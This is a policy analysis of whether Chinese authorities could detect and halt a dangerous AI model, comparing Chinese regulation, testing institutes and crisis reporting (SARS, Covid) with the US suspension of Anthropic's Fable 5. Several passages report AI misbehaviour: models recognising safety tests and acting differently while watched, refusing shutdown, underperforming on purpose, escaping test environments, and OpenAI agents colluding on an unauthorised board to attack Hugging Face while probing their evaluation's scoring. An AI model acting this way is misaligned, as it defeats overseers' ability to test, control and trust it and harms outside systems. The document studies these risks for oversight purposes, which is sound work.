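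The Manus case shows that Beijing can prohibit the sale of a company based abroad, though doing so may take months. Manus had Chinese founders but was based in Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it. A Meta spokesperson said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced an investigation. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase on 27 April in a one-line statement that told all parties to withdraw and gave no reasons. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) said the legal basis was China's security review of foreign investment.

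Meta had already completed the deal, and reversing it was slow. By June the two companies had separated their operations, but some Manus features were still active in Meta's products, The Next Web (2026) found. In August, about 15 weeks after the order, a group of earlier investors bought Manus back for $2 billion, and Tencent became its largest shareholder, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Beijing had undone an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, which few governments could have managed. The reversal changed who owned the agent, but Manus kept offering it throughout.

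In these interventions, the authorities acted against a share sale, a foreign takeover, a business model, or a product that millions of people were already using. They could learn what they needed from the news, company filings or the product itself, and none of the interventions stopped a hidden technical danger. These cases are good evidence that large Chinese companies obey once they know what officials want, but in none of them did officials halt a training run or the internal use of a model because of what the model might do.

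### Obstacles and the reply

The agencies that would have to order a halt do not form a single chain of command. Seven bodies signed the 2023 generative AI rules, and Article 16 divides supervision among departments with responsibilities ranging from public security to education. Singer and Sheehan describe the CAC and the NDRC as rivals for influence over AI policy, with the NDRC gaining ground after 2022 because the leadership wanted growth. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports a similarly dispersed response to OpenClaw. Besides the notices to state bodies, a vulnerability database under the industry ministry published security guidelines and the central bank issued its own warning. Having several agencies notice the same problem may be an advantage in ordinary times, but it is unclear which of them would contact the company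 if an unreleased model began to misbehave at night.

Local governments may also want the company to keep operating. While central bodies were warning against OpenClaw, agencies in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to startups that built on it, The Star reported. Singer and Sheehan cite Liaoning province, which wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Officials with such targets have a reason to describe a problem as minor, or to ask for more time before closing a firm that would help them meet those targets.

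A Chinese developer can train a model on chips in another country, where Beijing controls neither the electricity nor the data centre. According to the Library of Congress, the amended Cybersecurity Law now covers any overseas conduct that endangers China's cybersecurity and allows sanctions such as freezing assets when the consequences are grave, but freezing assets does not shut down a computer. Beijing would have to work through people, as it did with the founders of Manus, and could probably do so quickly if the engineers running the cluster work remotely from China. If they live abroad too, it may need the host government's help.

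Beijing has also eased its controls when growth suffered. The crackdown of 2020–22 took place while the economy looked strong, with growth of 8.4% in 2021. Singer and Sheehan put growth in 2022 at 3.1% and note that youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. ChatGPT had also shown that Chinese companies were behind in AI. Under these conditions, the CAC softened its draft rules for generative AI between April and July 2023. A regulator whose rules were rewritten within three months may hesitate to halt a leading laboratory on uncertain evidence.

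The usual reply is that these frictions disappear once the top leadership treats something as a priority. The tutoring ban supports this. The central offices of the party and the State Council issued it, and ministries and provinces carried it out even though it eliminated jobs and reduced tax revenue. The strict Covid-19 controls are a larger example, since local governments enforced them for nearly three years at great economic cost. The leadership abandoned those controls after the protests of late 2022, but a halt in an AI crisis might only need to last for weeks.

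This reply is convincing about what happens after the leadership has decided. An explicit Politburo order to stop a training run inside China would almost certainly succeed, because the state could cut the company's power if its managers did not cooperate. The obstacles matter more before such an order, when a provincial regulator or a single ministry has to act on its own authority or persuade someone higher up. The tutoring ban came more than four months after Xi's public criticism, and few crises would allow that much time.

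### The restriction of Fable 5

The United States showed in June 2026 that a state can halt a model without one-party rule. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend access to both versions by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

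The order left Americans free to use the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company disabled both models for everyone. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it covered some internal use, which China's generative AI rules do not. American staff could continue using the models, and the order did not address training.

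The government acted after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. This was the kind of technical danger missing from the Chinese record, but it was in a model already on the market, and another company's staff found it. Anthropic disputed the finding's importance. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the government acted quickly against a model that posed little additional risk.

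China was not clearly faster than the United States. The American order came three days after the release of Fable 5, and Anthropic complied the same day. The CAC took two days to open its review of Didi and two more to remove the app from stores. The American restriction was shorter, and the government lifted it on 30 June after 18 days. It had already allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

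The Chinese authorities probably have an advantage because they need to justify less. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Washington then used export controls, which govern foreigners' access, to shut down a service that Americans also used. The Cairo Review describes the decision as improvised among several agencies, with no settled authority over whether a company may release a model. A Chinese developer would find it much harder to refuse the first informal request. However, Washington also has informal influence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

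Anthropic could also object in public. It complied with the order, but on the same day it published its reasons for thinking the government was mistaken. A Chinese company would be more likely to object privately, if at all. This may make Chinese orders easier to enforce, but it also removes one way for officials to learn that they have stopped the wrong model.

Company safety work ended the episode. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extremely strong. The company had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, so it had a team ready to make the repair. A developer without such a team would probably have taken longer, and its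 government would have had to choose between keeping the model switched off and restoring it unrepaired.

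## Whether the state could recognise a dangerous model

A government that can close a company within days still has to know which model is dangerous. In the Fable 5 episode, Washington acted on what Amazon's researchers told it. Chinese officials could learn this from the assessment that companies undergo before a public launch, from state-backed institutes that test models, or from the developers themselves. The pre-launch assessment covers the most companies, but it tests mainly for forbidden content.

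### How a service gets registered

The duty to file comes from the 2023 Interim Measures. As Zhang and colleagues explain, Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any chatbot open to the public. Because the duty depends on the audience a service may reach rather than the model's capability, a company must file for a weak chatbot with a large following but not for a far stronger model that it keeps for its own engineers.

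Filing usually runs as follows:

1. The provider assesses its own model, or hires another organisation to do so. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with information about its training data and the questions it used.
2. Provincial reviewers check the file and put their own questions to the model, often through the kind of API access that Labenz described.
3. The CAC's headquarters decides whether to accept the filing and adds the service to a public list.
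4. The provider launches the service, monitors it and reports incidents. Regulators can inspect it later.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes filing as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI services in China. A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model goes through a shorter local procedure. The paper also says that the Cyberspace Administration of China works with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, and with similar bodies linked to the industry and public-security ministries. Reviewers therefore have technical help, but mostly from cybersecurity specialists.

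By the time a provider files, it has finished training the model and may have used it internally for months. An official who discovers a severe capability at this stage can stop the launch, but the weights already exist and engineers may depend on the model.

Chinese regulation leaves much of the checking of frontier models to the people who build them. Zhang Linghan, a professor who heads an AI governance institute in Beijing, described the rules in an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. According to the summary in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, the rules do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". If she is right, the state learns about a frontier model largely from the staff whose work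 it would have to replace.

### What the assessment looks for

Companies assess their services against GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard of April 2025. The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, not a mandatory one, but a provider that wants to pass has little reason to ignore it. It covers training data, tests before and after training, and monitoring after launch. Zhang and colleagues report that it addresses 31 risk categories, spanning content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. TC260's technical document of 2024, a forerunner of the standard, also had 31 risks and divided them like this:

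| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age |
| Commercial wrongdoing | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, use of a person's likeness |
| Unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate information |

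Seventeen of the 31 risks concern forbidden content or discrimination. None is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking or loss of control. A reviewer might classify bomb-making instructions as terrorism, but would still be judging an answer rather than finding out what the model could help somebody do.

The pass mark is also better suited to screening content than to preventing catastrophes. Under the 2024 document, a provider drew at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable, so a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. Regulators may be able to tolerate that rate for insults or factual errors, but they could not tolerate it for working instructions to make a pathogen, because a single good answer might be enough for someone to make one.

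A model that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents gets full marks whether or not it knows the answer, so an official who reads the company's file learns little about what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Dangerous-capability evaluations try to find this out, because a user may trick the model into answering or, if the company publishes the weights, train the refusals away.

Zhang and colleagues see more promise in the regime. They accept that current measures mainly address content and ordinary security, but point out that regulators already require tests before launch and set numerical thresholds. They recommend that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain frontier safety policies. The CAC could add such tests to a process that companies already know, which would be quicker than building a new agency. It would still need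 people who can design the tests and interpret the results. The government would also have to widen the scope of the Measures to cover models in internal use.

### What officials know about severe risks

Chinese officials know about the dangers that the filing standard leaves out, which TC260 has described in three successive versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, version 1.0 of September 2024 included the possibility that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that this version also refined the classes of risk and introduced principles for grading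 them.

Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance with several specialist institutions, including the CAC's data and technology centre, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), on the website of the state news agency Xinhua.

TC260's official *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists weaknesses within models, including deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities, refusing users' instructions and taking system permissions without authorisation. It also describes reported cases in which some models refused to shut down, others performed worse on purpose once they noticed a test, and others broke out of isolation and entered real systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour calls the validity of safety evaluations into question. In the preface, it also warns that AI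 is beginning to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control.

These passages are strong evidence that Chinese officials would understand a warning about loss of control. A reader of the framework would know what OpenAI's agents did in July and why it mattered. But TC260 relies on industry reports for its examples, and the framework does not test any Chinese model. The framework also acknowledges that only the developer designs a closed model's safety mechanisms and that outsiders find them difficult to audit, and those outsiders would normally include regulators.

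The framework covers severe risks alongside many other concerns. TC260 also counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as an AI safety risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, notes that the framework's list of risks includes ideological security, information cocoons and the loss of cultural diversity. It adds that an appendix recommends giving each AI agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and requiring human approval for high-risk operations. These precautions are sensible for a business that uses agents, and some would help a developer keep track of its own agents.

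Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use this non-binding framework as a yardstick when supervising companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Chinese companies might therefore take it more seriously than its legal status suggests.

Rules on agents may soon have more force. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. According to The Standard, the policy requires developers to get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, says would be the first of its kind in the world. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, urged particular vigilance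 over frontier models that leave their test environments and attack outside systems.

A mandatory standard would give officials a reason to demand tests of how an agent acts as well as what it says. It would be most useful if it covered agents that developers run on their own computers, but it is not yet clear that it will. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed. China's approach combines duties on developers with standards, security assessments and outside testing, but outside testers see only what the company gives them or releases publicly.

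Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September that regular professional testing still urgently needed to be set up for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. In the same report, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from China National Radio's website 央广网, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If regular testing of guardrails is still missing three years after the filing regime began, regular testing for rarer and more difficult dangers is unlikely to be in place.

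### The testers

The industry ministry's research institute, CAICT, has the longest public record of testing Chinese models. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". By May 2025 its quarterly update reported only on hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact. Ding concluded from this in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the scope of the updates had shrunk, but he later withdrew the judgement because he had missed a separate set of tests.

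In those tests, released in July 2025, CAICT examined how safely 15 models write computer code. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Zhang and colleagues report that one of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. Human uplift studies examine a similar question, so at least one state institute has tested for a capability that could cause serious harm.

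CAICT published most of its results without naming the models. This protects companies from embarrassment, and officials may well know the names, but the public cannot tell whether the two high-risk models stayed on the market or their developers fixed them. Other findings in the institute's November 2025 report mix severe and political concerns. CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke them.

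CAICT invited companies to register their models for its 2026 round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme includes coding models, agents and AI smartphones. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay away. The tests are useful for comparing the companies that take part, but they would not reliably find a model whose developer wanted to hide a problem.

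A second institute under the same ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting partners for another benchmark in July 2026. In its notice, the centre acknowledges that existing frameworks do not meet the needs of safety governance. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None of these is obviously about weapons or self-replication. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2024 document behind the filing standard, so it may largely follow the existing list. It will also include attempts to break models' restrictions, which could still reveal weak safeguards.

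Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to testing for catastrophic risk. Its July 2025 framework with Concordia AI sets thresholds for offensive hacking, biological threats and loss of control. Developers who follow it would predict a model's abilities before training, assess the model before release and monitor it afterwards. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework pairs this red line with two published question sets, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

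In the laboratory's own results from the same month, no model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception, and the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Chinese testers could therefore find early warnings in mid-2025 models and admit uncertainty about them, but those models are now well behind the frontier.

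The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's nominal counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, does not test models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents the country abroad and advises the government. Several of its members run evaluations, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These range from checking for answers that harm China's image to checking whether a model could advise on making dangerous chemicals, and Singer and colleagues found their quality sometimes unclear. The government avoided choosing one institution to lead the work by spreading it across a network.

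Private companies are also starting to test models. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, assessed version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model. It found substantial improvements over earlier versions, but also cases in which the model put finishing its task ahead of the restrictions on it, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun has a commercial interest in demand for assessments, but its executives rightly note that open weights allow outsiders to examine a model far more closely than a closed one. Chinese officials can examine any open model this way without the developer's help, but only after the weights have been released to everyone else too.

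Asia Society concluded in June 2026 that Beijing still lacked "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". It said that the institutes able to test models have little power over companies, and that the agencies with power cannot test models. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory are among these institutes, and the CAC is one of the agencies. In an emergency, the CAC could presumably summon experts from the institutes within a day. But they would be starting from scratch on a model they might never have seen, and only the company's engineers would know how to run it.

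The United States has a similar gap, as Asia Society notes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but cannot block a release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of pre-release access for classified evaluation, mainly of cyber capabilities. But American testers seem to be closer to the companies than Chinese testers are. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. Asia Society found no comparable relationship between Chinese test institutes and the security agencies.

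That comparison depends on public information, and China's security services publish very little. The Ministry of State Security or the military may have tested Chinese models in secret. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, so his ministry is at least paying attention to this capability. If the ministry tests models, it may mainly want to find out what foreign systems can do to China. Nothing public suggests that it monitors the models Chinese developers run internally.

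### Tests that models recognise

Even a well-equipped official tester could get a reassuring result from a dangerous model. Models increasingly detect that they are being tested, and some then behave better than they otherwise would. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, measured how often each model recognised a test and adjusted its responses. It used a version of an Anthropic test that places a model in fictional situations that threaten its goals or its continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports the results.

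Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so in 60% of cases, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 17%. The problem is not limited to Chinese models, as Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest figure, at nearly 80%. DeepSeek's low figure is not very reassuring, because V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the fiction, and the researchers thought it was just not capable enough to act on this consistently. More capable models tend to recognise tests more often, so the problem is likely to grow as Chinese developers catch up.

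Suppose four models each misbehave in 20% of situations when they do not suspect a test and never when they do, and that they recognise tests at the four rates Neo Research found. An official tester would see misbehaviour in about 17% of cases for the model with DeepSeek's rate, 12% for GLM's, 8% for Kimi's and 4% for Claude's. If the tester allowed up to 10%, as the 2024 content rules did, the two models that were better at recognising tests would pass and the other two would fail, although all four were equally dangerous.

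A real model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the published percentages do not separate the two. Recognising a test probably makes little difference for the questions that Chinese reviewers now ask, since a company that trains its chatbot to avoid a political subject wants it to avoid that subject with users too. It matters much more for tests of how an agent behaves when it has tools and some freedom. China would need such tests for its new agent rules.

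Company staff are better placed to deal with the problem, though they have not solved it. They can read the model's full reasoning, compare how it behaves in tests and in ordinary work, and look inside the network for signs that it recognises a test. An official with only an API key could do little of this. The state could demand fuller access, but it would still need researchers who knew how to use it. Clement Neo, co-founder of Neo Research, told the South China Morning Post that Western developers such as Anthropic had invested heavily in research on this kind of risk, while Chinese developers had concentrated on capability.

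Testers can also observe dangerous behaviour directly. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a closed test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, researchers said. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. The incident appears to be the escape that *Virtual Fireside* attributed to a badly configured environment. If so, it may reflect the testers' precautions as much as the model. It still shows that a government institute with no authority over a developer can observe an agent crossing a boundary, provided that it gives the agent a long task and keeps good records. A Chinese institute could run similar tests, with the advantage that it could call Moonshot and expect an answer.

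### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, is the best-documented example of the second test case, in which a model misbehaves inside the company that developed it. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and METR's findings come from its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, all published in August 2026.

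| Date in 2026 | Who | What they could examine | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | | Attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Its own systems | Disclosed the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Its agents and their evaluation | Found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them |
| 26 August | METR | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and messages | Published an independent account |

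OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim had made it public. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI had one of the largest safety staffs in the industry, and all of this was on its own computers, but it did not act in time.

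The delay weakens the case that company safety work is a reliable check. If OpenAI's staff could miss 700 agents for more than a week, a government would not need to be very good at detection to match them. The evaluation was part of the company's safety work, so a developer that never tested its models for hacking would not have had this accident, though it might have had a similar one later with a model whose abilities it had never measured.

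The same dates also show how much an outsider would have depended on the company. Hugging Face could establish that someone had broken in. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work, The Standard reports. But OpenAI held the records that identified the agents and showed what messages they had exchanged and what they were trying to do. METR's investigators could reconstruct the episode because they could study the agents' reasoning and messages, and they published their account more than six weeks after the attack began.

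The filing regime would not have helped if a Chinese developer had been responsible. The agents were running in an internal evaluation, not a public service, so the rules would not have required a review. China's CNCERT and public-security ministry monitor networks for threats, and they might have noticed unusual traffic leaving a large data centre before the victim did. They would then have known where to look, but they could not have told from the traffic alone whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or a company's own software.

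After the victim's public report on 16 July, Beijing could have ordered every large developer to search its records and suspend its cyber evaluations until the search was finished. It could probably have done so within a day, and a company would have found it hard to refuse. This is an advantage over a system in which each developer decides whether to look. But the quality of the search would still have depended on the people doing it. A developer with good logs and staff who knew how its agents normally behaved might have found the answer in hours, while one without them might honestly have reported that nothing was wrong.

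Hugging Face was also an outside victim that was skilled enough to notice an intrusion and free to announce it. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own network, there would have been no announcement on 16 July, and a search would have begun only when someone at the company decided to start one.

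## Whether warnings would reach the leadership in time

If an engineer at a Chinese developer saw agents behave as OpenAI's did in July, no regulator could see it from outside. The argument's third premise is that the engineer's warning would pass through a manager, the head of the company and a regulator to someone with the authority to order a halt. There is no public record of a Chinese AI company having to pass up such a warning. The best evidence comes from public health, where China built a reporting system to get warnings past reluctant officials and later had to rely on it.

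### Why bad news stalls

The standard account of divided authority in China is the "fragmented authoritarianism" model in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992). Below the very top, ministries, provinces and party bodies share power, and officials often need the agreement of others they cannot command. When a warning concerns several agencies, they may therefore bargain before they act. The top leaders still have power in this model. Its evidence comes mostly from economic agencies, because foreign scholars had little access to the security services or to local party secretaries.

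In the same book, Nina Halpern explains that agencies guard information because a superior who knows less than they do about their field usually has to accept their recommendations. In the early 1980s the leadership set up research centres that drew on experts from across the government and advised the premier's office. Halpern thinks the centres probably strengthened central authority, since leaders no longer had to depend on a single ministry's account. State testing institutes could give leaders a similar second opinion on AI, if developers gave the institutes enough access.

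Officials also have personal reasons to hide bad news. Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, examined what happens when superiors judge local leaders by figures the leaders help to produce. He compared each province's reported economic growth with its growth in electricity use and production, which attracts less attention and so is less tempting to falsify. The gap widened in years when a province changed leaders. This is consistent with political manipulation, but it does not prove that any particular figure was false. Wallace argues that falsifying data is less risky where there are no elections and no free press to expose it.

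Chinese leaders know about this problem. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became premier, said that economic output figures were "man-made" and that he preferred to look at data on electricity, rail freight and bank loans. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, argue that informal channels can partly replace formal reporting. A leader who distrusts a province's reports may still learn the truth from someone he knows there.

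Since Lieberthal and Lampton's research, Xi has strengthened the party centre's role in coordinating policy, and the Japan Forum on International Relations notes that some scholars now doubt the fragmented model. Centralisation should make orders easier to carry out, but it may not make subordinates more honest, because officials who fear their superiors more have a stronger reason to hide mistakes from them.

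People outside the government can sometimes raise the alarm instead, but they take a risk if the subject is sensitive. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, reports that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, and suspended her social media account after she warned about big-data surveillance and a national cyber identity system. Wang says people can complain more freely about AI scams and job losses. A claim that a leading Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model would probably be much more sensitive than either.

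### SARS, 2002–2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in mid-November 2002, and local health workers noticed the strange disease by mid-December. Experts from the Ministry of Health reached the provincial capital on 20 January 2003, according to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang's chapter in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). A week later, a joint team sent the province a report marked "top secret", but for three days no official with permission to open it was available.

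The secrecy rules also kept Guangdong's health officials from discussing the report with other provinces or with Hong Kong. Any infectious disease was a state secret until the ministry announced it, so doctors who warned the public risked prosecution. Guangdong acknowledged 305 cases at a press conference on 11 February, but its propaganda office stopped media coverage again on 23 February, shortly before the national legislature's annual session. When a Beijing military hospital admitted northern China's first SARS patient on 2 March, its doctors knew little about the disease.

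Beijing's city government then hid the scale of its outbreak from the party leadership, and military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry. According to Fewsmith's *China's Response to SARS*, the State Council declared on 2 April that SARS was under "effective control", based on a briefing from the ministry. The next day the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. His deputy raised the number to 22 on 9 April. The same day, Jiang Yanyong, a retired military doctor, said publicly that he knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals.

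The Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership group, met on 17 April and warned officials not to delay or cover up reports. Three days later the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the official count for the capital rose from 37 to 339. An epidemiologist who lectured the leaders that month said in Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013) that the true total had been available for Guangdong but not for Beijing.

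Four months passed between the first local alarm and the meeting of 17 April, and the health ministry had known of the disease for almost three of those months. But the ministry could not compel the army or the capital's government to cooperate, and the leadership was busy with a change of government. A warning about an AI model could likewise reach a research institute or a junior ministry and go no further. Secrecy contributed to the delay, but so did the fact that doctors did not yet understand the disease. The top-secret report did not mention signs that the disease was highly contagious.

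### The reporting system and Wuhan

After SARS, the government built an electronic system that let hospitals report infections directly to Beijing. In 2013 the head of the national health authority told the legislature that the average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020). The system helped during outbreaks of bird flu. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill that included notifying Beijing of an imported infection.

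Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, recalls that months before the first cases of Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, the director of China's national disease-control centre was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again. The dates below come mainly from Yang and from a New York Times investigation republished by the NZ Herald.

| Date | What happened |
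|---|---|
| 16 December 2019 | Wuhan Central Hospital receives a patient whose high fever does not respond to treatment |
| 27 December | A senior doctor at the city's main infectious-disease hospital sees seven patients from another hospital and warns that they may be infectious |
| 30 December | Local disease-control offices have counted 25 cases. Two urgent city directives leak online, and the director of the national centre sees them |
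| 31 December | Experts from Beijing arrive. Wuhan makes its first public announcement, and the government informs the World Health Organization |
| 3 January 2020 | Some of the first cases enter the national reporting system. Wuhan sets narrow criteria for counting new ones |
| 7 January | Xi gives the Politburo Standing Committee instructions on the outbreak, by his own later account |
| 18–19 January | Wuhan discloses new cases after weeks of reporting none. Visiting experts conclude that the situation is grim and tell senior officials in Beijing |
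| 20 January | The national government begins to take decisive measures |
| 23 January | The authorities lock down Wuhan |

Hospitals could have reported these patients themselves, because the electronic system had a category for pneumonia of unknown cause. Instead they deferred to local health officials, who did not want to pass on bad news. Yang points out that local disease-control centres answered in practice to their own city or provincial governments. The system had sped up the paperwork, but doctors still felt they needed local permission to use it.

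Beijing found out through the leak anyway, only three days after the senior doctor saw his seven patients. Most of the delay came afterwards. City officials told visiting experts that the illness was mild. They counted only patients who had been to one seafood market or had close contact with another patient, which hid much of the evidence that the virus was spreading between people. A district official told one hospital to wait until superiors notified it before reporting cases. The authorities also investigated or punished doctors who had warned their colleagues, including Li Wenliang, who later died of the disease.

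If Xi's account is right, a warning reached the top leadership 13 days before the government acted decisively, but it may have been much weaker than the evidence justified. Yang argues that officials and experts had good data, including several genetic sequences of the virus, but relied too heavily on the theory that people were catching it from animals at the market. An AI company's managers could similarly report an incident to regulators the same day but describe it as a badly configured test.

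China has since tried to fix the reporting problem by law, but it took more than five years. The health commission published a draft in October 2020, and the legislature passed the revised infectious-disease law in April 2025. The law allows officials to use the strictest measures against an unidentified disease, and it protects people who report one. A second law, passed that September, gives further immunity to people who report health emergencies. In February 2026 the authorities announced rewards for the first person to report important signs of an outbreak. Yang thinks China is now better prepared, but that the old political incentives still limit what the reforms can achieve.

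### The cost of the delay

*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, Nature, 2020) examines how much the lost weeks mattered. It estimates that mainland China had about 114,000 cases by 29 February 2020, and calculates how many there would have been if the same measures had begun earlier.

| Start of measures | Reduction in cases | Approximate cases remaining |
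|---|---|---|
| As happened | – | 114,000 |
| One week earlier | 66% | 39,000 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% | 16,000 |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% | 6,000 |

The model divides people into those who can catch the virus, those incubating it, those who can pass it on and those who have recovered. It uses anonymised data on people's movements to simulate how travellers carried the virus between cities. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee called the work partly "a fairly standard exercise" but also an important study. According to a Johns Hopkins review of the paper, quickly finding and isolating infected people had the greatest effect, while the travel restrictions came too late to make much difference to the total number infected.

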